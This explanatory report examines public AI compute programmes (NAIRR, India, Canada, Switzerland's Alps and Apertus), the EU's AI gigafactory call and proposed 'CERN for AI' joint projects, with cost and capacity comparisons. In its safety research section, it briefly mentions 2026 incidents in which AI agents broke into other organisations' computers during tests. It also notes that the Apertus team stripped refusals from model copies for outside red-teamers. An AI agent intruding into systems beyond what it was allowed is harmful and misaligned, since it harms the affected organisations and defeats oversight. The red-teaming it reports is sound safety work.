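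In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR, which covers a web portal, training and user support. NSF also plans to spend about $100 million on up to ten regional AI hubs. Community College Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026) explains that NSF will pay for coordination and teaching, while the hubs' partners must secure the technology themselves. In both cases the federal government is mostly paying to organise access to compute that someone else provides. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* adds that senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR formally, since it still lacked permanent status.

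India has taken almost the opposite approach, with its government paying up to 40% of eligible users' bills with private providers. By late 2025 it counted more than 38,000 chips in the scheme, for which users paid less than a dollar an hour on average. It also gives some developers very large shares. In 2025 it announced that Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, would get 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months to train a model for Indian languages. That comes to about 18 million GPU-hours, three times the main Apertus run and 120 times the largest British award above.

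Canada's 2024 strategy funds both the building and the use of computing power. It set aside up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to encourage commercial data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies buy computing time. The money for computing time can help users soonest, because a new supercomputer takes years to build.

| Programme | Money | Who can use it | Scale |
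|---|---|---|---|
| US: NAIRR | $35 million for the operations centre, about $100 million for hubs | US-based researchers and educators | about 900 teams and educators since 2024 |
| UK: AIRR | £225 million for its largest machine, Isambard-AI | UK researchers, companies and charities | 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI |
| IndiaAI Mission | about $1.25 billion over five years, less than half of it for compute | start-ups, researchers and public bodies | more than 38,000 chips by late 2025 |
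| Canada: sovereign compute strategy | C$2 billion over five years | researchers and companies | new public supercomputers planned |
| Switzerland: Alps | – | Swiss researchers and their partners | 10,752 GH200 chips |

The budgets aren't directly comparable, because some pay for hardware and others for support or unrelated parts of an AI strategy. The results are even harder to compare. Operators mostly publish the number of projects and users, which shows that people want free or cheap compute but not what difference it made. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* claims that many teams could hardly have done their research without the programme. One group is training a model on more than 134 million images to recognise crop pests, weeds and plant diseases. That sounds useful, but NSF is judging its own programme. A better test would use reviewers' scores to compare teams that narrowly won an award with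 teams that narrowly missed one.

### What public machines have trained

BLOOM was the first very large language model trained on a public supercomputer. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained it between March and July 2022 on Jean Zay, a French state machine near Paris. The training used 384 Nvidia chips, and French research agencies granted machine time worth about €3 million. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, but outsiders could download BLOOM and study how BigScience had built it.

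BLOOM was weak for its size. BigScience trained it on 366 billion word fragments, or about two per parameter. The month training began, researchers at DeepMind published evidence that about 20 per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of compute. BLOOM's lasting value was that researchers could study it, and that it showed a publicly funded computer could train a model this large.

Apertus has a much better balance between size and data. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the developers trained both on 15 trillion word fragments from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. They left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even where an older copy of the page was available. They published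 the parameters. They also published the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts for rebuilding the dataset, most of which developers of open-weight models usually keep private.

The 70-billion-parameter version took about 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 chips. CSCS built Alps to serve many sciences, and the training run exposed faults that ordinary jobs hadn't. A bug in the chip driver made performance erratic, another in the operating system crashed whole nodes, and the main file system couldn't deliver data steadily enough. When the team checked which websites had opted out, the traffic looked like a cyberattack to internet providers. Coles and colleagues point out that the providers could have blocked the centre's addresses and cut off the other scientists who use the machine.

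Public money therefore also buys engineers who know how to run such a job. The Swiss team applied that knowledge to Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, which also accepts images and sound. The paper *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the performance problems closely resembled earlier ones, so the engineers solved them faster.

The new version also gives a more realistic idea of how much computing time such a project needs. Its main training runs took about 2 million GPU-hours, but the project received 9 million. A computing budget that covers only the final run leaves out trial runs, evaluation and the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. The team also had to share Alps, and for about two weeks Apertus could train only on nights and weekends because another project needed the whole machine.

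The results are mixed. In the team's own tests, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight ones. Both Apertus models also recognise Polish and Ukrainian speech with fewer errors than the specialised audio models in the comparison. But in a test of finding information in texts of 128,000 tokens (word fragments), the 70-billion-parameter model scores 65.9%, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B scores 94.1% with about an eighth as many parameters. On short factual questions, the larger Apertus model gives a false answer 60% of the time and the smaller one 72%.

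A ministry might choose Apertus for a task in Romansh, or because it needs to know what data the model was trained on, but it would be unlikely to choose it for its general ability.

### How far this is from the frontier

Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the 70-billion-parameter model took 6.74 × 10^24 operations to train. The rule of thumb from the first section gives nearly the same answer, since 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion word fragments is 6.3 × 10^24. The largest published estimate for a frontier model in 2025 is Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. That is about 74 times Hernández-Cano and colleagues' estimate for the 70-billion-parameter model.

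By the same rule, BLOOM took about 3.9 × 10^23 operations. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in the same year with about 2 × 10^25, or 52 times as many. So the largest of these public runs grew about 17-fold in three years, while frontier runs grew about 25-fold. Public machines clearly didn't catch up, though two pairs of models are too few to show a trend, and the frontier figures are outsiders' estimates.

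A country can't close this gap by training for longer. The Swiss team estimates that 4,096 chips could train Apertus in about 90 days. At the same efficiency, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take all 10,752 chips in Alps about seven years, with no one else able to use the machine. By then the model would be far out of date. In 2024, Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10^29 operations might be possible by 2030, about 30,000 times as many as Apertus needed.

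### What critics object to

Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that universities can't study the most advanced AI if they can't train it, and that shared clusters costing $10–100 million are at least 100 times too small. He wants governments to build an "AI telescope", the largest computing centre in the world, for more than $100 billion over time, which he notes is over ten times the NSF's annual budget. A small cluster can't reproduce a frontier model, as he says, but most research on such models doesn't require retraining them, so his argument is a weak reason to reject smaller programmes.

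Another objection is that the money ends up with the companies that already dominate AI. This is largely true for hardware. Alps and Isambard-AI both run on Nvidia chips, and a government that buys such a machine remains just as dependent on Nvidia. But it becomes less dependent on cloud companies, and its researchers can change the software down to the chip drivers.

Companies that donate computing power can influence which research gets done. Some of NAIRR's industry partners work directly with researchers on selected projects, and the topics, expectations and deadlines vary by partner. A scientist who relies on a company's donation may also hesitate to publish the failings of that company's models. A public programme meant to provide independent tests of AI products should therefore pay for at least the computing power used in those tests.

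Machines also age quickly, and governments find it easier to announce a new one than to maintain an old one. NSF has paid about $4 million to keep Bridges-2, a supercomputer in Pittsburgh, running for two more years, until September 2027. Old hardware can still be useful. PSC's *Bridges-2* reports that the machine has served more than 1,500 projects, and CSCS used its older A100 chips to prepare data and test models while it trained Apertus on newer ones. Age matters most to a government that wants to compete at the frontier, while a university can still test small models on slow chips.

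### How much compute research needs

Supporters of public compute reply that it is meant for research, independent testing and safety work, which need much less. The claim holds for testing. Running a finished model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each word fragment, a third of what training takes. A thorough test that processes a billion word fragments needs about 45,000 times less compute than training the same model on 15 trillion. For Apertus, that would be about 130 GPU-hours. Running a model usually uses the chips less efficiently than training does, but even if the test took ten times as many GPU-hours, it would use only about an eighth of a British starter award.

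Apertus also provides evidence that safety research is possible at this scale. Language models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them, which can leak private data or infringe copyright. To stop Apertus from learning whole passages by heart, Hernández-Cano and colleagues didn't train it on its errors in predicting some of the word fragments. Even after seeing a text 128 times, the model rarely reproduced it word for word, and the change made little difference to its performance on other tasks. Nobody had shown this before for a model of that size. Outsiders couldn't have done the experiment on a finished commercial model, because the change has to be made during training.

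Researchers have since used the Apertus models to study how false answers arise. They trained a small classifier to read the 8-billion-parameter model's internal signals and predict when it is making something up. Xu and colleagues report a score of 0.90 for the classifier, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Because the Apertus team publishes intermediate versions of its models, others can see when in training an unsafe behaviour appears. Before releasing Apertus 1.5, the team disabled refusals of dangerous requests in copies of the model, as a criminal might, and gave outside testers access to those copies.

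There is much weaker evidence that public computing power helps researchers study the dangers of the most capable systems, such as the 2026 incidents in which agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Researchers can't learn much about this from Apertus 1.5, because the team didn't design it for such work or test it on tasks that take several rounds of tool use. Stronger open-weight models are a better substitute, and public machines can run some of them. But if a company keeps its model's parameters secret, outsiders need its permission to look inside the model, however many chips they have.

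The reply also depends on the programmes giving priority to safety research, and this varies. In its 2024 call, the NAIRR Pilot considered projects on reliability, interpretability and resistance to attack before those in other fields. By 2026 these topics made up one of four broad goals, alongside scientific discovery, training and wider use of shared resources. A government that pays for compute mainly to improve safety would do better to reserve hours for safety research. It wouldn't need many, since a tenth of Alps would provide about 9.4 million GPU-hours a year, slightly more than the entire Apertus 1.5 project received.

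## What is the European Union building, and can it reach the frontier?

The European Union wants private consortia to build up to seven AI gigafactories, and it has promised to buy part of their computing time. As of December 2026, it hadn't chosen the builders. A finished gigafactory of the larger kind could repeat the training run of xAI's Grok 4 in about nine months. But the first sites probably won't open before 2028, and they may open with less than half their final number of chips. By then the frontier will have advanced. The plan is more likely to give European researchers, companies and public bodies extra computing power than to produce a rival to the leading American models.

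### From supercomputers to gigafactories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body in Luxembourg, runs the programme. It buys supercomputers jointly with European governments and shares out the time on them, and has set up 12 so far. Its board consists of the European Commission (the EU's executive), 38 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026).

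EuroHPC JU also oversees 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, an investment of €2.6 billion. An AI Factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with free technical help for start-ups and small companies. The most powerful of these supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany, has a capacity of about 24,000 H100-equivalents, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026).

EU governments considered these machines suitable mainly for mid-range models. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), in force since 20 January 2026, allows EuroHPC JU to support gigafactories as well, which need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the best AI Factory. Three to four times JUPITER's capacity is 72,000–96,000 H100-equivalents. This minimum does not depend on how much computing capacity American developers are using by the time a site opens.

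### Who pays, who owns the machines and who gets to use them

A government that wants to host a gigafactory must promise its share of the money before the call for bids opens. EuroHPC JU and the participating states then jointly buy computing time. The EU pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and one or more participating states must at least match this. The consortium that builds the site pays for everything else, including electricity and staff.

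The regulation lets the EU pay in two ways. It can help to buy the equipment, in which case EuroHPC JU owns a corresponding part of it for at least five years, or it can promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. EuroHPC JU had intended to let bidders choose, but the July 2026 call offers only the second option, so EuroHPC JU won't own any of the equipment. The consortium has to raise the money itself, and it receives public payments over five years once the site has passed a technical audit. This protects taxpayers if a site never opens, but it leaves the builders without public money before then, when they need it most. Having a guaranteed customer should make it easier for them to borrow.

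The EU and each contributing state get computing time in proportion to what they pay. If a site's equipment costs €3 billion, and the EU and the host country each contribute the full 17% (€510 million), together they get about a third of the time, and the consortium sells the rest. Each state decides how to use its own share. The EU's share is free for public bodies, for small and growing companies' own innovation projects, and for industrial research under certain EU programmes. EuroHPC JU has to reserve part of it for EU-funded research, and must step in if one group of users gets far too little for its needs.

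The lead partner in each consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be under European control. The EU can restrict or exclude companies from other countries to protect its security or autonomy. A chip supplier may join a consortium, under stricter rules on conflicts of interest. Otherwise the consortium picks its suppliers through an open tender that must consider security of supply. A board made up of the Commission and the funding states must approve any change of ownership that affects the public interest and any sensitive deal with foreign users. These rules put a European operator in charge but don't prevent it from using only American chips.

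### The call of July 2026

EuroHPC JU opened the call on 30 July 2026, for sites of two sizes. The chip numbers in the table are minimums, in H100-equivalents.

| Per site | Medium (four planned) | Large (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money in the second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
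| Power for computing at full size | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |

The EU's contribution to all seven sites combined is €1 billion in the first phase and up to €4 billion in the second. Matching money from the states brings the total to up to €10 billion. The Commission expects this to attract at least €20 billion from investors, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. But only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The rest depends on the EU's long-term budget from 2028, which the member states haven't agreed yet.

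Even with that budget, the public share might fall short of €10 billion. If the EU and the states each paid 17% of the cost of computing equipment, the sites would have to spend €29.4 billion on equipment alone to receive the full amount. EuroHPC JU estimates that developing and running a gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, or €28–35 billion for seven. If equipment made up 70% of €31.5 billion, the midpoint of that range, the public share would be at most about €7.5 billion.

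Prospective bidders complain that public money covers only the AI chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays a report from the news portal Reporter. That is an exaggeration, because EuroHPC JU also counts memory, networking, software and dedicated cooling as equipment. But it doesn't count the building or general utilities, so the bidders are right that the public will pay for less than a third of a typical site.

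### Who wants to build one

In 2025 the Commission asked who might be interested in building AI gigafactories. It expected four or five answers and got 77, for 60 locations, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The Commission had hoped to select the winners by the end of 2025, but EuroHPC JU didn't open the call for bids until July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. On 22 October Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported that nobody had submitted a bid and that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December.

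Two more extensions followed. On 5 November EuroHPC JU gave bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027, so governments could complete their budget procedures. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) also told all bidders to resubmit their drafts and finished bids for technical reasons. The deadline for large sites then moved to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027.

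Several groups have publicly expressed interest, though that doesn't make them confirmed applicants. Spain's consortium wants a large site and includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. Portugal has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain. Glenn Lockwood, who follows the supercomputing industry, also lists a Bavarian project near Schweinfurt, a Nokia-led group from Finland, Estonia and Latvia, and a Romanian consortium. The Romanian consortium has a problem because a host country must commit its money in advance, and Romania isn't among the 18 states that the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists as having signed the joint procurement agreement.

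Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called the delay very regrettable but said that governments had asked for it. She hopes projects can start within a year. Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* infers that the first large site will be ready to launch in December 2027. EuroHPC JU allows up to 18 months between signing a contract and opening, so a site contracted in spring 2027 might not open until autumn 2028.

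Some bidders are losing patience. The Czech company České Radiokomunikace is building a data centre near Prague and wants to expand it into a gigafactory. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the project, told the Czech site Lupa.cz that another unexpected delay looked unprofessional and that Europe needed investment instead of more paperwork (*Sliby vs. realita*).

### Could a gigafactory train a frontier model?

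Training a model on the scale of Grok 4 would take roughly 75,000 chip-years at the efficiency of the Swiss Apertus run. If each Swiss chip counts as one H100-equivalent, a medium gigafactory at full size would need a year to do this and a large one nine months. A large site in its first phase would need almost two years. Frontier developers probably use their chips more efficiently than the Swiss team did, which would shorten these times. However, all these estimates assume that the site does nothing else.

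In practice, other customers will be using most of the machine. A consortium only has to try to give public users a single block of chips for exceptionally heavy jobs. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips working together for months, so a European laboratory would need a firmer commitment.

The run would also cost about €1.3 billion, assuming a price of €2 for each of its roughly 660 million H100-equivalent chip-hours. In the first phase, the EU and the states together plan to spend €2 billion on computing time at all seven sites over five years, enough for one and a half such runs. But they plan to use 40–50% of that time for ready-made AI services, such as translation and document analysis, which would leave too little for even one run.

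Private companies spend far more. At an exchange rate of $1.08 to the euro, Amazon's 2026 budget of $220 billion would cover the whole €30 billion planned for the gigafactories in about eight weeks of spending, and the €1 billion the EU has firmly committed in two days. Not all of Amazon's budget goes to AI, but the gigafactory money will be spread over several years. A single private site can cost more than all seven gigafactories. In 2025 Oracle reportedly ordered $40 billion worth of Nvidia chips for one OpenAI data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle has reportedly placed an order for $40 billion*.

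The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, considers the European plan too small and has asked for about 200,000 top-end chips in linked campuses. If each chip does the work of two and a half H100s, that is 500,000 H100-equivalents. The seven gigafactories would have at least 600,000 at full size. So the EU's plan compares fairly well in total, but it splits the chips among seven consortia in at least seven countries.

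Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) describes an earlier version of the plan with five sites of at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each. The new version has more chips in total but allows smaller sites. The funding rules encourage countries to spread the sites out, because each state has to pay only for a site on its own territory. A government may pay for a larger machine in another country, but it has little reason to. Proposals for a joint laboratory are meant to solve this problem by having several states share one project.

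### What the EU spends on models

A computing centre doesn't produce a model unless someone also pays for researchers and data. In October 2025 the Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring Europe's leading AI developers and researchers together. A central element is an EU-wide competition for projects to build open frontier models. The regulation allows EuroHPC JU to give the winners free computing time on AI Factories and gigafactories. The winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses in Europe. But the regulation doesn't guarantee them a minimum amount of computing time or set aside money for salaries.

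The EU's earlier model projects were much smaller. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 universities, companies and computing centres, began work in February 2025 on open models for all the EU's official languages. The project has a budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU, and receives computing time separately. The Latvian company Tilde won 2 million GPU-hours in an EU competition in 2024. It used them to train a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages, which it released in September 2025. Training a model like Grok 4 would take about 330 times as many GPU-hours, on faster chips. Such projects can serve languages that large companies neglect, but they are too small to show whether a European team could train a frontier model.

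European companies may reach the frontier through their own projects. In Paris in December 2026, the French AI developer Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, promised to develop computing capacity in Europe for cutting-edge models. This was one of several plans by eight large European firms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth a little over €3 billion in total, which is less than EuroHPC JU's estimate of the cost of a single gigafactory. Mistral already trains large models, so it can use a big machine itself, while many gigafactory bidders still have to find customers who need one.

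### Will anyone rent the machines?

The consortia will have to sell at least two thirds of their computing time, and some bidders doubt that they can. Industry experts told Reporter that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They put current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running finished models, and complained that gigafactories would have to divide their capacity equally between the two. They may have misunderstood the rules. At medium sites, EuroHPC JU plans to divide equally only the time that public authorities buy, and the split is between development platforms and ready-made services. A consortium can sell the rest for running models.

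The most obvious large customers are American. Data-centre operators in Europe often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because this gives them a faster return, according to Commission analysis cited in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). The gigafactory rules let such companies rent a large share of a site and run their own services on it. Those services may be exempt from most of the sovereignty conditions, although the site must still screen the end users. A programme meant to reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies could therefore build data centres for them.

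EuroHPC JU argues that large customers make a site viable in its early years. Bidders must present a plan with deadlines for attracting more European users later. This approach is reasonable, since an empty European data centre wouldn't help anyone either. But a cloud company with a long contract has little reason to leave, so European users' access depends heavily on whether EuroHPC JU enforces these plans. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, supports the gigafactories but asked for strong safeguards in the selection process (*Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, 2026).

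There is some European demand. České Radiokomunikace has signed agreements with Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise, which together want to use tens of megawatts. That would be a good start for a site that needs 120 megawatts at full size, but both companies would probably have to find their own customers for at least part of that capacity.

### Does it help if the chips are American?

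The hardware will stay American for now, as Stan notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (2026). The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get chips, and links the letters to the EU's trade deal with the United States. EuroHPC JU expects each site to run on European-controlled software within four years of opening, but it only encourages the use of European chips. In the Czech project, for example, the European company Bull would supply servers made in Pardubice, but they would contain Nvidia chips.

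The Commission still considers control of the site important. European staff would run it under European law, and the core systems would keep their data in the EU. This reduces the risk of a foreign supplier cutting off service or passing on data. Chips already installed would keep working even if the supplier refused to deliver more. But the site would quickly fall behind without new chips, so a government that wants to keep training frontier models would still depend on the United States.

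### Should public machines chase the frontier at all?

Supporters of "Compute for Good" would rather use public computing power for work that companies neglect. The figures for a large gigafactory support their case. In the first phase, the EU and the states would spend €80 million a year there, which at €2 an hour would buy 40 million chip-hours. That is enough for six training runs the size of Apertus's main one, or 4,000 of the initial awards that British researchers receive. Many scientists could do useful work with that, but it is far too little for a frontier developer.

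The Commission argues that Europe can't rely on others for the most capable AI. Virkkunen called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity", according to Quartz (2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen pointed out in December that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. The Council of the European Union also expects regions that can build frontier models to lead in innovation and attract the best researchers.

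These are good reasons to want large machines in Europe, but they don't show that gigafactories are the way to get frontier models. If good enough open-weight models remain available, a country can reduce its dependence by running them on its own machines. If the EU wants its own frontier model, it will have to give one team far more computing time than the current plan provides. A training run on the scale of Grok 4's would take more than 16 years, even with all the computing time that the EU and the states would buy at a large site in the first phase.

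## Should countries build a frontier model together?

Countries outside the United States and China could probably train a good large model together, but keeping it at the frontier would cost far more than most proposals allow for. It would also only partly protect them, because the chips would still come from an American company. A joint project would be easier to justify if it had a more modest goal, such as research on reliable AI or a shared model to fall back on.

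### What a "CERN for AI" would do

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". They differ most in what they would do about the companies already building frontier models.

- Some plans would replace those companies' training runs with a single joint project. The version that the Future of Life Institute (2024) describes would train all frontier models in one facility and share them under the supervision of an international agency.
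- Others would add a publicly funded developer to the existing ones. Most European plans belong here.
- A few would leave the largest models to the companies and only do research. Chatham House presents a research coalition in the spirit of CERN as a possible answer to the lack of a single global institution for safer AI.

Politicians often don't say which of these they mean. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*. Such a council could be a new developer or just a body that hands out grants. The Science|Business opinion piece *The European Commission is playing with words* accuses the Commission of borrowing such terms for plans that fall far short of them.

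### Four designs

Four proposals are detailed enough to compare. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution that would study how to make AI reliable and then use the results to build large models. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of bridge powers. Belfield proposes that the United States lead a project with its allies and the big AI companies. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) suggests merging the efforts of existing national laboratories and companies into one business.

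| Design | Members | Money | Who decides | Who may use the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU and EEA states, with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion in the first three years | a board of member states, with advice from two expert boards | licensees; outer members get less access to sensitive technology |
| Abecassis and colleagues | bridge powers, which they don't list | each member gives money, compute, data or staff | appointed managers under the oversight of member states | members, probably under licence |
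| Belfield | the United States, its allies and companies | hundreds of billions of dollars from states and investors | the US government, after consulting the others | members, through a central service or licensed national bodies |
| Tan and colleagues | Canada, Japan, South Korea, the UK, several European states and others | existing national budgets, state orders and shareholdings | a company's management, in a structure still to be negotiated | each country runs its own adapted version |

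A joint project has to choose between giving every member a say and making decisions quickly. Belfield considers three voting systems: unanimity, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. He fears that any of them could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he expects the US government to make the decisions. Allies could object or leave, but leaving is a weak threat once they have paid for machines in the United States, where Belfield wants to put them for security.

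Petropoulos and colleagues would give programme directors wide freedom to choose and stop research projects, as the American defence research agency DARPA does. They recommend a Joint Undertaking as the legal form and hope it could move like a start-up. But Joint Undertakings can be slow. EuroHPC JU is one, and its gigafactory call opened half a year late and was then held up by governments' budget procedures.

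Tan and colleagues would begin with a few laboratories and let the structure develop. Members would share the expensive first stage of training (pre-training) and jointly sell one service. Each country's own company or laboratory would then adapt the model to its language and run it locally, much as national airlines fly the same type of aircraft. No member would have a permanent right to a fixed share of the work, and the joint company would have to meet milestones or close. This plan gives governments the least to fight over, but they may find it hard to pay for something that does not guarantee their own industry any work.

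The rules on access matter as much as those on voting. A country that can use the model only through a central service in another country depends on that country much as a customer depends on OpenAI. If it gets the parameters and runs the model itself, nobody else can cut off its access, but thieves have one more place to steal the parameters from. Belfield compares this option to a uranium enrichment plant that supplies power stations abroad, with inspectors monitoring the licensed users. Abecassis and colleagues leave the decision to the founding members, and expect a project with many owners to share its technology more widely than a single state would, because the owners would rarely all agree to withhold it.

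They also compare their partnership with three options countries already have. A country can import closed models, which are strong but which the supplier can withdraw. It can adopt open models, which cost little but trail the frontier. Or it can back a national champion, at high cost and usually with weaker results. In their table, only the partnership does well on all three of performance, sovereignty and cost. However, the other three options already exist, while the partnership is rated on how its supporters hope it will turn out. The table is adapted from one by Tan and colleagues, but it omits the original's row on research consortia, which included proposals for a CERN for AI. Tan and colleagues judged these uncompetitive because they have the wrong incentives for making a product and little access to capital.

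### What it would cost

Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of the leading training run and computing cluster by extrapolating from past growth of 2.4-fold a year for training and 1.9-fold for clusters.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

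Adding the two rows would count some machines twice, because the cost of a run includes its share of the hardware. Neither row includes staff. Buying a leading cluster every year from 2026 to 2028 would cost about $37 billion. This agrees well with the €30–35 billion ($32–38 billion at $1.08 to the euro) that Petropoulos and colleagues take from an earlier study, *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues.

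The shares below assume that the partners are the EU (with a $21 trillion economy), Japan ($4.3 trillion), the UK ($4 trillion), Canada ($2.3 trillion) and South Korea ($1.9 trillion), and that they pay in proportion to national income, as CERN's members do. The last column uses a much higher estimate, $500 billion over four years, from *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026).

| Member | Training run, 2028 | Cluster, 2028 | Leicht's project, per year |
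|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $4.1 billion | $12.9 billion | $78 billion |
| Japan | $0.8 billion | $2.6 billion | $16 billion |
| UK | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | $15 billion |
| Canada | $0.5 billion | $1.4 billion | $9 billion |
| South Korea | $0.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $7 billion |

The 2028 cluster would cost the five members about 0.06% of their income, which they could clearly afford, but that is still a lot for public spending on AI. The EU plans to spend at most €5 billion on all seven gigafactories, and its share of the cluster would be more than twice that.

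The projections look too low, though. The leading cluster of 2026 was projected to cost $5.7 billion. According to Leicht, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month just to rent xAI's Colossus cluster, so it spends $5.7 billion in less than five months. Oracle's reported order of $40 billion worth of chips for one OpenAI site is almost twice the $20.6 billion projected for the leading cluster of 2028. The four largest American technology companies spend that much in about ten days, though not all of it on AI. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method has significant limitations, and mention that Anthropic's chief executive expected single training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

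Leicht's estimate is higher mainly because he prices a whole laboratory, including trial runs and the AI agents that now write much of the researchers' code. He thinks the project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which would cost $275–300 billion including their data centres. With each chip counted as two and a half H100s, they would provide over 12 times the planned capacity of all seven gigafactories. Staff would cost another $65 billion, and $80 billion would go on keeping voters' support, for instance through cheaper electricity and payments to regions that host data centres. The rest would pay for rented machines, energy, foreign coding agents and the takeover of about half of the coalition's existing AI sector.

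Leicht says that his numbers may be far off, and some aren't quite consistent. He budgets $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, but at his rates of $5–8 million a year they would earn at most $4.8 billion over four years. He is also a sceptic who expects no government to try this. Even if his estimate is three times too high, the project would cost over $40 billion a year, more than three times as much as Petropoulos and colleagues assume.

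A coalition this expensive might also be hard to hold together. Leicht doubts that Japan, South Korea or the UK would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for their security. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia, which would have to pay about 0.5% of their combined income every year. The United States could also tempt a member away with data centres or an exemption from export controls. Leicht therefore wants members to commit most of their money irrevocably in advance.

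Money alone doesn't supply researchers either. Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who have moved away, such as someone born in France who now works for Google in California. It shows how many people a project might try to recruit back home, and Leicht's staff budget gives an idea of the cost.

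### What earlier joint projects show

CERN solved a similar financial problem. The cost of particle accelerators outgrew the budgets of universities and then of small countries, so European governments paid for them together. Seifert suggests that one of CERN's early champions was worried about decline, so the project may have been partly an attempt to catch up, though he calls his own history of CERN close to propaganda. But CERN's main accelerator has been in use since 2008, while an AI cluster becomes outdated within a few years. CERN also had no companies competing with it, as a joint AI project would. And its founding treaty bars military work and requires it to publish its results, whereas frontier models have obvious military uses. Belfield concludes that a joint project of the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable.

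He prefers the comparison with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies such as the UK, Canada and the Netherlands. Partners belong to one of three tiers, depending on how much they pay, and the tier affects how soon they get aircraft and how much technology they receive. The programme shows that allies will pay for a project they don't control. But it also became notorious for delays and cost overruns, which would be a serious problem in AI, where a new model appears every few months.

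Tan and colleagues chose Airbus because it is one of the few joint projects that beat established competitors. France and Germany, later joined by the UK and Spain, paid for the early aircraft and promised to buy them. Each country specialised, with the UK making the wings and Spain the tail. The A300 made its first commercial flights five years after the founding agreement of 1969. If training costs grow 2.4-fold a year, a frontier model would cost about 80 times as much after five years, so a project that slow would miss its target.

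Airbus also had an easier market. It sold to a few airlines, many of them state-owned, so governments could guarantee demand. AI services have hundreds of millions of users who can easily switch supplier. In mid-2025 the French company Mistral had less than 4% of the chatbot market even in France, according to Tan and colleagues. Governments could order a joint model for ministries and armed forces, but those orders alone wouldn't pay for a new cluster every year.

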